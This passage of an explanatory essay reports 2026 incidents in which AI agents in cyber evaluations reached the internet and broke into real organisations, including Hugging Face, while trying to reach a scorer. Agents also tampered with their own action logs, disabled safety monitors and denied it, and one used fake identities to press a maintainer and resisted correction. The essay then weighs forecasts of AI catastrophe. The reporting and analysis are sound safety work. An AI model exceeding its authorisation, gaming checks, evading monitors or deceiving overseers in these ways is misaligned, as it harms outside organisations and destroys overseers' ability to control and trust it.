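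Some of the 898 tasks were probably impossible, since 198 had never been solved by any model. Agents stuck on such tasks began to act without authorisation. They probed their surroundings, found flaws in an internal service that supplied them with software, and used it to reach the internet and leave messages for one another. Between 11 and 13 July they also broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, ran code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

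Three investigators from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, then spent six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts roughly 1,200 agents on the main message board, more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents in the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be unusually persistent. The rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

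According to OpenAI, the agents wanted to cheat by finding the solutions, but METR concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the scoring program worked. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had found a way to produce the flag for any of their tasks, but they expected the scorer to read their records and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. METR used an automated analysis to label the motives of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. It labeled about 60 as mainly trying to understand or reach the scorer, and about 30 as mainly trying to find solutions or other agents' records. METR did not check these labels closely and thinks the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

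OpenAI's scorer made no such check. An agent could have passed by submitting the flag it had already worked out, so hundreds of agents attacked a company to get past a check that didn't exist. The attack seems to have had no further purpose. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" but was mapping out what it could do.

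The agents correctly identified what they had permission to do. One wrote in its reasoning, the text a model produces while deciding what to do, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." METR found an agent that refused to take part and another that did not take the most damaging steps. But of the 533 agents that had been on the board for some hours before the attack, over 90% took part. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, no more than 6% of them used the board. In that case, participation was rare across the whole test but very common among agents that had found the board. Most of those agents had a task they couldn't solve and plenty of time. OpenAI also found that participation rose with the amount of reasoning it allowed an agent.

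OpenAI traces part of the tendency to training. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, copied it and received the reward. Such cheating became more common over the training runs that produced the main model. Carlsmith's boat-race example shows the same fault on a small scale.

Many of the agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to crash them or ruin their own task, because the results would help other agents to cheat. A coordinator told one agent to go ahead only if it would accept "permadeath", and it decided to proceed. Most stories of revolt would instead lead us to expect agents that try to preserve themselves. The agents did gather resources, as Omohundro's argument predicts, and 66 of the 100 showed an interest in credentials or shared infrastructure. OpenAI described the attack as a by-product of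 trying to solve the test, but that does not fully explain why agents would risk ruining their own tests to help others. OpenAI had trained the main model to collaborate with other agents, which may explain the behaviour, but METR did not investigate how it arose.

The agents' attempts at concealment most resemble the false readings in the grid example. At least 20% of the agents in METR's data showed an interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and about 7% tampered with them, though only in small trials as far as METR could see. OpenAI reports that no attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. But METR found altered entries in the transcripts OpenAI had supplied, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement unless the two refer to different logs. According to both accounts, the agents' stated aim was almost always to fool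 the automated scorer, and there was little or no sign that they intended to fool people. A falsified record misleads a human investigator just as well, even if the agent only meant to fool the scorer.

To reach its findings, METR had to rely on AI agents to read more than a thousand transcripts, many of them millions of words long. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. METR did not catch them lying but isn't confident that it would have noticed if they had lied.

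Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. Agents had been using improvised message boards since May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, after an outage, OpenAI discovered that agents had gained administrator control of an internal service. It took the service offline, fixed the flaws it knew about and resumed cyber tests two days later. The people in charge of incident response did not yet understand the significance of the message boards.

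OpenAI also played no known part in ending the attack. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same time, for reasons METR couldn't establish, and on 13 July Hugging Face locked out the rest. Hugging Face disclosed the attack three days later without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's decisive alert came on 19 July, when agents were taking control of part of its research infrastructure. The next day, OpenAI connected this incident to the attack on Hugging Face.

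### Three breaches that nobody had noticed

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs, from three tests, in which a Claude model broke into a real organisation's systems. In each test, the model had to find a flag on another machine in a fictional network and was told it had no internet access. It did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that provided the test environment. Anthropic had also left off the filters and monitoring it uses on its public models.

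| Model | Runs | What it did | When there were signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Took credentials and reached a production database at a company with the same name as the fictional target | Recognised in all four runs that the system was real, and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, then used credentials taken from one company | Considered the possibility, then decided that it was in a simulation |
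| Internal research model | 1 | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Concluded that the target was real, and stopped |

Anthropic saw no evidence that any of the models was pursuing a goal of its own, and it considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. This is convincing for much of what happened, since a human tester given the same false assurance might also have attacked a realistic-looking target. It is less convincing for Opus 4.7, which continued after working out that the company was real. In two of the four runs, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

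Mythos 5 wrote early in its run that publishing the package on the real internet would be wrong. It then took the machines' 2026 date as proof that the environment was staged. It never reconsidered, even when strangers' computers began installing the package. The false belief was convenient, because giving it up would have meant giving up that route to the flag. Anthropic accepts that the model went to unacceptable lengths, whatever it believed.

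The earliest of these breaches happened in April, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular noticed any of them at the time. The software registry's security systems removed the malicious package after about an hour. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had detected nothing. Anthropic points out that the newest of the three models behaved best, but each model faced a different test, so this could be a coincidence.

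### One stubborn agent in a British test

On 28 July AISI's security team noticed data leaving one of its test machines through a network that disguises where traffic comes from. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) traces this to a 122-run exercise in which seven models tried to break into simulated networks. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations.

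Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two in a single run. The actions occurred in 9 of Mythos 5's 43 runs (21%), 1 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35 (3%) and none of the 44 runs with the other five models. The 21% is an unreliable estimate of how the model generally behaves, since most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by one agent.

That agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and created several fake identities to press one of them into approving the code. When somebody challenged it publicly, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also left messages offering to work with other agents, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real harm, although it says the margin was narrow in several cases.

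AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters. It hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone because it didn't think this was necessary. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that the task had no legitimate solution. The prompt can't be the whole explanation, because the agent acted the same way in runs where it had everything it needed to solve the task properly. AISI believes the agent did all this to complete its task, but isn't sure when, or whether, the agent understood that the people were real.

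Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) reports that Anthropic, in a later review, found it "very difficult to shift Mythos 5 away from the attack once it began", even after telling the model that it was on the wrong path and was dealing with real developers. This seems more serious than the original deception, because human oversight includes correcting a system as well as stopping it, and here correction largely failed. AISI could still stop the system, and terminated every run within an hour of the alert, about three days after the activity began. Anthropic considers its newer models less likely to do such things.

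Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls this sort of conduct "genie behavior". The term suits most of the July cases better than "revolt" does, and the behavior resembles that of Wiener's enchanted broom. Unlike the broom story, however, the July cases also involved false names and later attempts to hide what had been done.

### Agents at ordinary work

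The July incidents all happened in tests of hacking skill with protections switched off, so they are a poor guide to everyday use. OpenAI later ran the same kind of test with the instructions and software that surround its public products, and found that the tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. These results are preliminary and come from OpenAI's own evaluation of its products. Even a very low rate can matter when agents share what they find, since the main message board in July began with one agent asking for help.

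The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) describes two cases from ordinary internal coding jobs at OpenAI. On 3 October, an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol that had been told not to send messages on the workplace chat app switched off safety alerts intended for the security team. On 6 October, a GPT-6 Astra agent removed its own monitor while copying code from another project, then told the programmer that it hadn't. OpenAI had also seen several other agents launch software with monitoring switched off. The company doesn't yet know whether the models were overzealous in following instructions or have a particular tendency to evade monitoring.

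The first looks like an instruction taken too far. The second is more troubling, because an agent that removes its monitor and denies it has taken the first step that the revolt scenario requires. But language models also make false statements about their own work by mistake, so the denial alone doesn't prove that the agent meant to deceive. It would help to compare how often such agents remove monitors with how often they remove other code of similar length and importance, which is the kind of control condition that Summerfield and colleagues asked for.

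On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written, but never run, scripts that would secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. According to the Hindustan Times article *‘Significant loss of control’*, OpenAI thinks the cause may be safety training meant to make models resist malicious instructions hidden in what they read, but it isn't certain.

Other reports are less serious or less certain. In July, while generating and carrying out example tasks on random web pages, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website, which marked it as spam. The research group Transluce found crude and apparently unsuccessful attempts by AI agents to hack a Canadian government site in May and June. Transluce thought the attempts resembled the behavior of OpenAI's agents but couldn't confidently attribute them.

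The number of reports grew quickly after July, but companies had started to look for misconduct, so the increase doesn't show that misconduct grew equally quickly. In late September, Parekh (2026), citing Axios, wrote in *AI* that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes. Nobody can turn that number into a rate without knowing how many runs they searched and how serious each episode was.

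### How people regained control

People regained control in the major incidents, but they had more trouble noticing that they had lost it. AISI took about three days to notice what its agent was doing, then one hour to stop it. OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on Hugging Face nine days after the agents first broke in. Anthropic took about three months to find its earliest breach, long after the run had ended.

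OpenAI was able to act once it understood what was happening. On 20 July it disabled 311 repositories agents had used for messages, removed 22 administrator accounts they had created, stopped the test and began rebuilding the affected cluster. By 25 July it had halted all training and use of the main model and models derived from it. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day its review began. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, also records a temporary halt in training.

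In September OpenAI paused training of its most capable models for the second time since July, by Parekh's count. Some press accounts attribute the pause to an agent that got round its internet restrictions during a training run on 20 September, and others to agents that probed US government websites during the summer. OpenAI also delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September because its researchers had raised safety concerns, according to Associated Press.

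The pauses are good evidence that developers can still stop their systems, but weaker evidence that they will do so early enough. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff had an alarm and correctly identified the test causing it, but let the test continue even though they could have stopped it.

### Unauthorised action and lasting independence

Stuart Russell calls these incidents "significant loss of control events". Whether he is right depends on the definition. In September, a United Nations scientific panel defined loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. By that definition, OpenAI had arguably lost control of some agents for much of July. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* requires that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. By that definition, OpenAI had not lost control, because although rebuilding a cluster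 is expensive, the company knew how to do it and did.

None of the incidents was a revolt in the full sense. The agents defeated particular safeguards, and some hid their actions, but as far as anyone can tell they did so to finish a task, to fake having finished it or to help other agents do the same. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that they planned for what came afterwards. The models ran on computers that the developers or testers controlled, so ending a run ended the agent. A system with lasting independence would need to keep itself running elsewhere, pay for it and withstand people's attempts to remove it. RepliBench found some of those skills in models in 2025, but no agent in these cases combined them.

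The 2026 Safety Report, published in February, judged that current systems lacked the capabilities to cause loss of control but were improving in relevant areas such as autonomous operation. The report could draw on the staged tests of 2025, but it predates all the real incidents described here, the first of which occurred in April. The July attack casts some doubt on its judgement, because hundreds of agents divided up work, found previously unknown flaws, and broke into a well-defended company while their own developer noticed nothing. The attack doesn't overturn the judgement, because the agents mainly lacked the ability to survive once people responded.

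Some of the agents' work survived them. OpenAI wiped the first message board on 6 July, and within two days agents had built another, using a model that had learned the habit in training while an earlier board existed. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found keys and code that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator control. In the British test, too, later agents continued from where an earlier one had stopped. Engineers who shut down such a system therefore also have to find anything it left behind that a later one could use.

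## How likely do forecasters think it is, and how far can their numbers be trusted?

No system has yet escaped for good, so researchers can't calculate the probability of the full revolt scenario from the incidents of 2026. They have asked people for estimates instead. Most of the figures in circulation come from three projects, each covering a different outcome.

### Three projects and what they measured

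The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), an American non-profit, held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 people took part over four months. Some were specialists in a particular risk, such as AI or nuclear weapons. Others were superforecasters, people with an outstanding record on short-range questions, mostly about world politics. The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

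The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The organisers counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people survived. They also asked about a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert gave a 12% chance that AI would cause one, and the median superforecaster gave 2.13%.

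In autumn 2023, AI Impacts, a research group in California, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Katja Grace and colleagues published the journal version in October 2025 as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. One question asked how likely it is that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% and the mean 16%, so a minority must have given very high figures. A second version asked about the same outcome caused by human inability to control future advanced AI systems, and the median was 10%. A third asked about future AI advances in general, but only within the next 100 years, and the median was 5%.

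The third project was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. FRI ran it in April and May 2023 with 11 sceptics and 11 people worried about AI. The participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. FRI defined this as extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, either the population stays below 1 million or the world economy stays below $1 trillion a year. At the end of the project, the median estimate was 0.12% among the sceptics and 20% among the worried group. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) gives the full results, and *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025), published in the journal Risk Analysis, is the newest version.

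| Outcome | Who answered | Median answer | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes extinction by 2100 | AI experts / superforecasters, 2022 | 3% / 0.38% | Extinction |
| AI kills a tenth of humanity within five years, by 2100 | The same | 12% / 2.13% | Mass death |
| AI causes extinction or permanent disempowerment, no date | AI researchers, 2023 | 5% | Extinction or lasting loss of control |
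| Inability to control AI causes either of these, no date | AI researchers, 2023 | 10% | Loss of control with one of these results |
| AI causes extinction or unrecoverable collapse by 2100 | Worried / sceptics, 2023 | 20% / 0.12% | Extinction or collapse |
| AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | The same | 2045 / 2450 | A shift of power, welcome or not |
| Machines can do every task better than people | AI researchers, 2023 | Even chance by 2047 | Neither extinction nor loss of control |

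None of these questions is about a revolt. If machines made every important decision in 2100 and eight billion people lived comfortably but couldn't overrule them, humans would have lost control, yet both FRI extinction questions would resolve as "no". Conversely, if terrorists used an obedient AI to design a virus that killed everyone, FRI would count this as extinction caused by AI, although nobody had lost control of a machine.

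The 10% figure from AI Impacts comes closest to the revolt scenario, but it includes futures in which people simply hand over control and leaves out a revolt that people put down after great damage. In the question about displacement, which concerns power directly, participants gave the year by which they expected AI to dominate humans at least as thoroughly as humans dominated other species in 2023. But they gave dates rather than probabilities, and some of them might welcome that dominance.

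The figures are also older than their publication dates suggest. Participants in the tournament stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the newest answers in the table date from 2023. The journal articles of 2025 reported opinions from two or three years earlier, before any of the real incidents in the previous section.

### Why months of debate changed so little

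According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the organisers hoped that specialists and skilled forecasters would reach shared estimates if they argued with each other and were paid for accuracy. In most risk categories, their estimates didn't converge. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, suspected that many participants had never really encountered the arguments about AI and could hardly absorb them while working through a dozen other questions.

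The adversarial collaboration tested this explanation. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side and tried to summarise that person's view. In a final survey, both groups could state the other side's best arguments much as that side had put them.

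The two groups still disagreed after the debate. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Little of even that fall came from the debate. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because of how governments and the public had begun to respond to AI. Such limited change may be normal for adversarial collaborations. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey of scholars who had taken part in such projects. About 34% said that they or their opponent had changed their beliefs, 24% said neither had, and 41% said it was complicated.

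FRI had picked the participants because they disagreed. In the tournament, all the sceptics had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, had recommended or approved the worried participants. The 20% therefore doesn't represent the opinion of AI experts in general. The project is valuable for what it found about why the two groups' estimates differed.

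Both groups thought it very likely (90% for the sceptics, 88% for the worried group) that by 2100 AI would surpass human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. But they disagreed about how long AI would then take to far surpass people, how often AI systems would develop goals that might lead to extinction, how hard it is to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

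The difficulty of killing the last survivors accounts for some of the gap between the two groups. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the sceptics' median was 1% and the worried group's was 32%, a 32-fold difference, compared with about 170-fold for existential catastrophe. Timing accounts for more of the gap. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, to a wider set of very bad outcomes that also included widespread misery and a halving of the population through misalignment.

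The sceptics also argued that too many separate things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, while the worried group argued that too many would have to go right for it to survive. Suppose there are five independent safeguards, each with an 80% chance of working. If humanity needs all five to work, its chance of survival is 0.8⁵, or 33%. If the safeguards are backups for one another, so that any one is enough, its chance of dying out is 0.2⁵, or 0.03%. Carlsmith multiplies the probabilities of six premises, which matches the second case because a single false premise blocks the catastrophe he describes.

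The main disagreement seems to be whether good alignment research is a backup for good regulation or each is useless without the other, and multiplying probabilities can't settle it. The two groups mostly answered from their general view of the world. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they put less trust in theoretical arguments with many steps. The worried group started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal for others, as when humans reached new continents and many of the large mammals there died out. Both groups appealed to precedent, but neither precedent fits machines that people build and sell.

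### What each side said would change its mind

FRI wanted to find events before 2030 that would shift the participants' estimates. Participants and staff came up with about 250 ideas and turned the best 33 into questions. For each one, participants estimated how likely the event was, and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if it happened. These answers have to fit together:

P(catastrophe) = P(event) × P(catastrophe if event) + P(no event) × P(catastrophe if no event)

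Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a worried participant who starts at 25% and considers an event with a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, her estimate drops to 6.2%. If it doesn't, her estimate has to rise to 29.7%, because the average of the two, weighted by their probabilities, must equal her current estimate (0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 = 25). If she expected her estimate to fall on average, she should already have lowered it. The same rule limits the sceptics. Someone at 0.1% can't consistently think there is more than a 10% chance of later moving above 1%.

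One of the best questions was whether METR (the evaluation group that later investigated the Hugging Face attack) or a similar body would find before 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. A positive finding would make the sceptics more worried, and years of progress without one would somewhat reassure the worried group. Either answer should therefore bring the two sides slightly closer. For the median pair of opponents, the expected gap shrinks from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

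Otherwise, different developments would change the two groups' views. The sceptics said they would respond most to the development of lethal technologies and to demonstrations of AI seeking power in harmful ways. The worried participants cared more about progress in alignment research. Faster economic growth from AI and many commonly debated capability milestones would have changed neither group's views much. For both groups, one of the most informative events was a change of mind among their own peers. This could reflect conformity or a sensible inference that people they trust have learned something.

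The July 2026 attack resembles the demonstrations that the sceptics wanted, since agents collected credentials and broke into a real company without anyone staging the break-in. It doesn't clearly meet METR's three conditions, because the agents did not keep themselves running once people responded. Worried and sceptical participants might also disagree about whether the agents were early rebels or more like students cheating in an exam. Rosenberg and colleagues warned that, when asked about a system resisting shutdown, people who already expect AI to be dangerous will picture an alarming case, while sceptics will picture one that barely fits the wording. Asking the same 22 people again would be well worthwhile.

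### When a longer story seems likelier

People find detailed stories convincing, which is a problem for both foresight scenarios and numerical forecasts. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an experiment with 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in July 1982. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the probability of both that suspension and a Soviet invasion of Poland. The average estimate (a geometric mean, which limits the effect of extreme answers) was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the two events together.

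Probability theory rules this out. If B is the suspension and A the invasion, then

P(A and B) = P(B) × P(A given B) ≤ P(B)

because no probability is greater than 1. Every future that contains both events also contains the suspension, and relations could have broken down for other reasons, such as a clash over Cuba. The forecasters presumably found the suspension easier to believe once they had a reason for it. No individual contradicted himself, since each person saw only one version, but two comparable groups of professionals ranked the part below the whole.

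The AI Impacts survey shows the same pattern. The median was 10% for extinction or disempowerment through an inability to control AI, but 5% for AI causing either outcome in any way, including loss of control. AI Impacts had found the same two medians in its 2022 survey. It said then that different respondents had answered each version, so the difference might be noise, or might come from the habit of mind Tversky and Kahneman studied. The 2023 samples were several times larger and the medians didn't change, so noise is a less likely explanation. But the means were only about three points apart (16% and 19%), and because people tend to give round numbers, a small shift in opinion can move a median from 5% to 10%. The 10% shouldn't be quoted as if researchers had weighed the control problem against everything else AI might do.

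A detailed scenario such as AI 2027 can be improbable even if each of its steps is likely. If a story has 20 steps and each is 90% likely given those before it, the whole story has a 12% chance. Each added detail makes the story less probable and, often, more persuasive. A reader who notices that one story is improbable may also mistakenly dismiss its outcome, although many other stories could lead to it. It is better to estimate the probability of the broad outcome first, then use the stories to check whether any important route is missing.

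In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a related problem, good-story bias. People learn what a realistic future looks like partly from films and novels, which need a plot. He noted that films rarely show humanity going extinct suddenly, with no warning and nothing to replace it. Such a film would be dull, but that doesn't make the event less likely. A machine revolt has an enemy, a turning point and a fight, so by Bostrom's argument we should suspect that it seems more probable to us than it is.

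This bias is a reason to distrust our first impression of the scenario, but it is unclear how much to correct for it. The worried participants in FRI's project defended their estimates with arguments about goals and competition, and a danger that seems cinematic may also be real. The bias could also make estimates too low, if sceptics reject the idea because it sounds like a film.

### How the wording changes the answer

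Ezra Karger, an economist who helped run the tournament, has described a separate survey in which FRI asked members of the public about extinction. When people answered in percentages, the typical estimate was a few per cent. When they answered in the form "1 in X" and saw examples of rare events, such as being struck by lightning, it fell to less than one in a million. On a percentage scale, 1% looks like the smallest reasonable answer. Superforecasters have more practice with small probabilities, but even they have little practice estimating the probability of extinction.

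Dates also depend on how the question is worded. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, researchers gave an even chance that machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, and an even chance that they could do the same for every *occupation* by 2116. The dates are 69 years apart, though they should be close because an occupation is made up of tasks. RAND's review, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, suggests that the later milestone also requires businesses to adopt the technology, but respondents were told to consider feasibility and ignore adoption. (RAND discloses that language models drafted most of the review and that its researchers checked and revised the text.) Respondents seem to have pictured something harder when they thought of whole jobs.

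Both dates had also moved a long way in a single year. In 2022 the median was 2060 for tasks and 2164 for occupations. Part of the change may be a sensible reaction to ChatGPT and its successors, but the date for occupations moved by 48 years, so respondents' opinions about it were presumably not very firm to begin with.

### Forecasts that nobody has been able to score

Rosenberg and colleagues note that most evidence on forecasting skill comes from questions about world politics that close within two years. In one comparison of superforecasters with other forecasters, the average question was open for 214 days. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who identified superforecasters, and his colleagues have found that experts can beat simple extrapolation over 25 years on some subjects, though their forecasts are far less accurate over that period than over two years. Nobody knows how much skill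 remains in forecasts made 77 years ahead, the time between the FRI project and 2100.

Waiting a few years doesn't help much to show which group is right either. If a 20% risk were spread evenly over those 77 years, it would come to about 0.29% a year. Three quiet years would then be 99.1% likely if the worried group was right, and almost certain if the sceptics were. Someone who began by finding the two views equally credible should now give the worried view a probability of 49.8%. The worried group doesn't expect the risk to be evenly spread, so particular events before 2100 may be more informative than the passage of time.

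The same forecasters' answers to shorter-term questions are an indirect test of their estimates. In the 2022 tournament, AI experts expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and superforecasters expected it in 2035. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. Both groups' dates were too late, and the superforecasters' error was twice as large. This is a reason not to give the superforecasters' 0.38% extra weight simply because of their record in politics. But it is only one question, and someone who underestimates how fast AI learns mathematics can still be right that it won't kill everyone. Some worried forecasters have expected faster progress than actually occurred. When the AI Futures Project graded the AI 2027 scenario, it measured progress at about 65% of the predicted pace.

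Older forecasts of AI progress have a poor record. RAND cites an analysis of 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, in which experts' predictions looked no different from laymen's or from earlier predictions that had already failed. Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020), who ran a small Delphi study on how to improve such forecasts, also judge in *Forecasting AI Progress* that most past attempts were not very effective. They mention one exception. In 1995 the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965, extended the line, and correctly predicted that a program would overtake the best human player in 1997.

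The chess forecast worked because it had a rating that measured exactly what was being predicted, thirty years of data, and a known target. For a revolt, developers can chart the length of the tasks AI systems complete, but there is no agreed scale for how strongly a system tends to resist correction, and nobody knows what value would be dangerous. The experts in the Delphi study ranked finding ways to check forecasts before they fully resolve among their highest priorities. FRI's questions for 2030 are an attempt at this, although by FRI's own measure even the best of them would settle only a small part of the disagreement.

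### Forecasts that change what they predict

Forecasts about AI can affect how AI develops. The RAND review gives Moore's Law as a precedent. In 1965 Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling regularly. The industry then planned around the trend, and companies invested to keep up with it because they expected their competitors to do so. Moore called it more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy. Predictions that very powerful AI will arrive soon may work similarly by attracting money and talent.

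Warnings can also reduce the risk they describe. One worried participant in FRI's project halved his or her estimate from 60% to 30% during the two months, partly because public concern about AI had grown and made a slowdown of research more likely. If public warnings helped cause that concern, they also helped make the original 60% too high. If the world were safe in 2100, it would be very hard to tell whether the worried forecasters had been wrong or people had listened to them, because we can observe only one history.

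One way around this is to ask for conditional forecasts, such as the chance of a lasting loss of control if governments require outside approval for large training runs, and the chance if they don't. RAND recommends this because a bare probability doesn't help an official decide what to do. An official who knows that an event has a 20% chance still doesn't know whether a new law would reduce it to 19% or to 2%. Conditional forecasts would be just as hard to check as the existing ones, but they would address the official's decision. At present, one forecaster may give 5% assuming that the world reacts sensibly while another assumes that it does nothing, so averaging their estimates mixes answers to different questions.

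### Preparing without a probability

If the numbers are this weak, perhaps foresight studies can do without them, and RAND makes the best case for this. Defence planners disagree about how likely a war over Taiwan is, but they plan for one anyway. They choose scenarios that are "plausible, consequential, and demanding of preparation" and work out how to respond. RAND would use scenarios about advanced AI in the same way, to find gaps in a country's preparations. On this view, a revolt can be worth planning for even if it is improbable.

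This works well for measures that are cheap or useful in many different futures, because they make sense whether the probability is 0.12% or 20%. RAND's examples include technical experts in government and the capacity to test AI systems. The players in its insurgency game wanted a back channel to Beijing, which would be worth having even if the attacker were human.

But the reply still depends on a judgement of probability, because somebody has to decide which scenarios are plausible. Tversky and Kahneman's forecasters would have found the invasion of Poland followed by a diplomatic break more plausible than the break alone. A committee that selects scenarios for their plausibility, without estimating probabilities, may likewise favour those that make the best stories. The test is also too easy to pass, since a competent team could write fifty plausible and consequential scenarios in a month,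 more than any government could prepare for.

The reply fails altogether when a budget has to be divided. Suppose a programme costs $5 billion and would cut the probability of a machine revolt by a tenth of whatever it is now, and suppose that the revolt would do $10 trillion of damage. The expected benefit is

probability × 0.1 × $10 trillion

This comes to $200 billion, or forty times the cost, at the worried group's 20%. It comes to only $1.2 billion at the sceptics' 0.12%, in which case the money would do more good elsewhere, perhaps on preparing for pandemics. (Those percentages are for existential catastrophe, so they serve here only to show the range.) The scenario is equally plausible and equally consequential in both cases, so whether the spending is worthwhile depends on the probability.

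RAND acknowledges the problem in its review but doesn't solve it. It points out that money spent on speculative scenarios isn't available for present ones, and that hasty regulation may burden small companies and discourage research without anyone knowing what was lost. It also concedes that the appeal to catastrophic risk, taken to extremes, can justify almost any amount of precaution. It advises governments to look for actions that are useful in many scenarios. That is good advice for deciding what to fund first, but the difficult choices concern how to spend the remaining money, including on expensive measures that would be wasted unless the revolt scenario is a serious possibility.

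Even there, a decision-maker doesn't need a precise number. In the example, the programme is worth its cost if the probability is above 0.5%, so the decision-maker only has to judge whether it is. Most of the figures in the table are above 0.5%, although they measure other outcomes, and several sceptics in FRI's project described a 1% risk as high. One wrote that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying called for the same policy response as a 25% chance. People with very different estimates may therefore agree on a good deal of spending. They will disagree about measures whose break-even point lies between their estimates, such as a long halt to AI development, which would cost far more than $5 billion.

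Officials could also spend in stages, committing more money as evidence comes in. RAND suggests reassessing plans if, for example, AI systems come to do more than half of all AI research. But it also notes that AI has already passed professional examinations and mastered tests that were meant to last for years, and that no single milestone of this kind changed policy dramatically. A finance ministry could avoid this by deciding beforehand how much it will spend when a given threshold is crossed. RAND advises against committing to specific responses in advance, arguing that nobody can foresee the circumstances. A ministry that followed this advice would still have to argue about the probability.

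## How could people lose control without any revolt?

People could lose the ability to run their own institutions even if no machine ever disobeyed them. This passive form of loss of control, gradual dependence, happens through decisions that seem sensible at the time. The grid operator in the first section gave up manual control this way over fifteen years. That operator had no competitors, though, and competition is a large part of why the process is hard to stop.

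### Four steps in a freight company

Suppose a freight company with 600 lorries employs 40 dispatchers to plan its routes. It buys software that does the same job, and for a year the dispatchers check every plan. When they change one, the lorries usually arrive later. The manager therefore keeps only six dispatchers, for emergencies. Cutting the other 34 saves €1.7 million a year, almost as much as the company's annual profit of €1.8 million. She also has a personal reason to delegate. Duke Corporate Education's *AI excels at complicated decisions but complex ones demand human judgment* observes that a leader's bad decision is a career problem, while an algorithm's bad decision is "a vendor problem".

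Skills then decline along with staff numbers. The six remaining dispatchers see only unusual cases, and nobody new learns the trade, because beginners used to learn it by doing the routine work.

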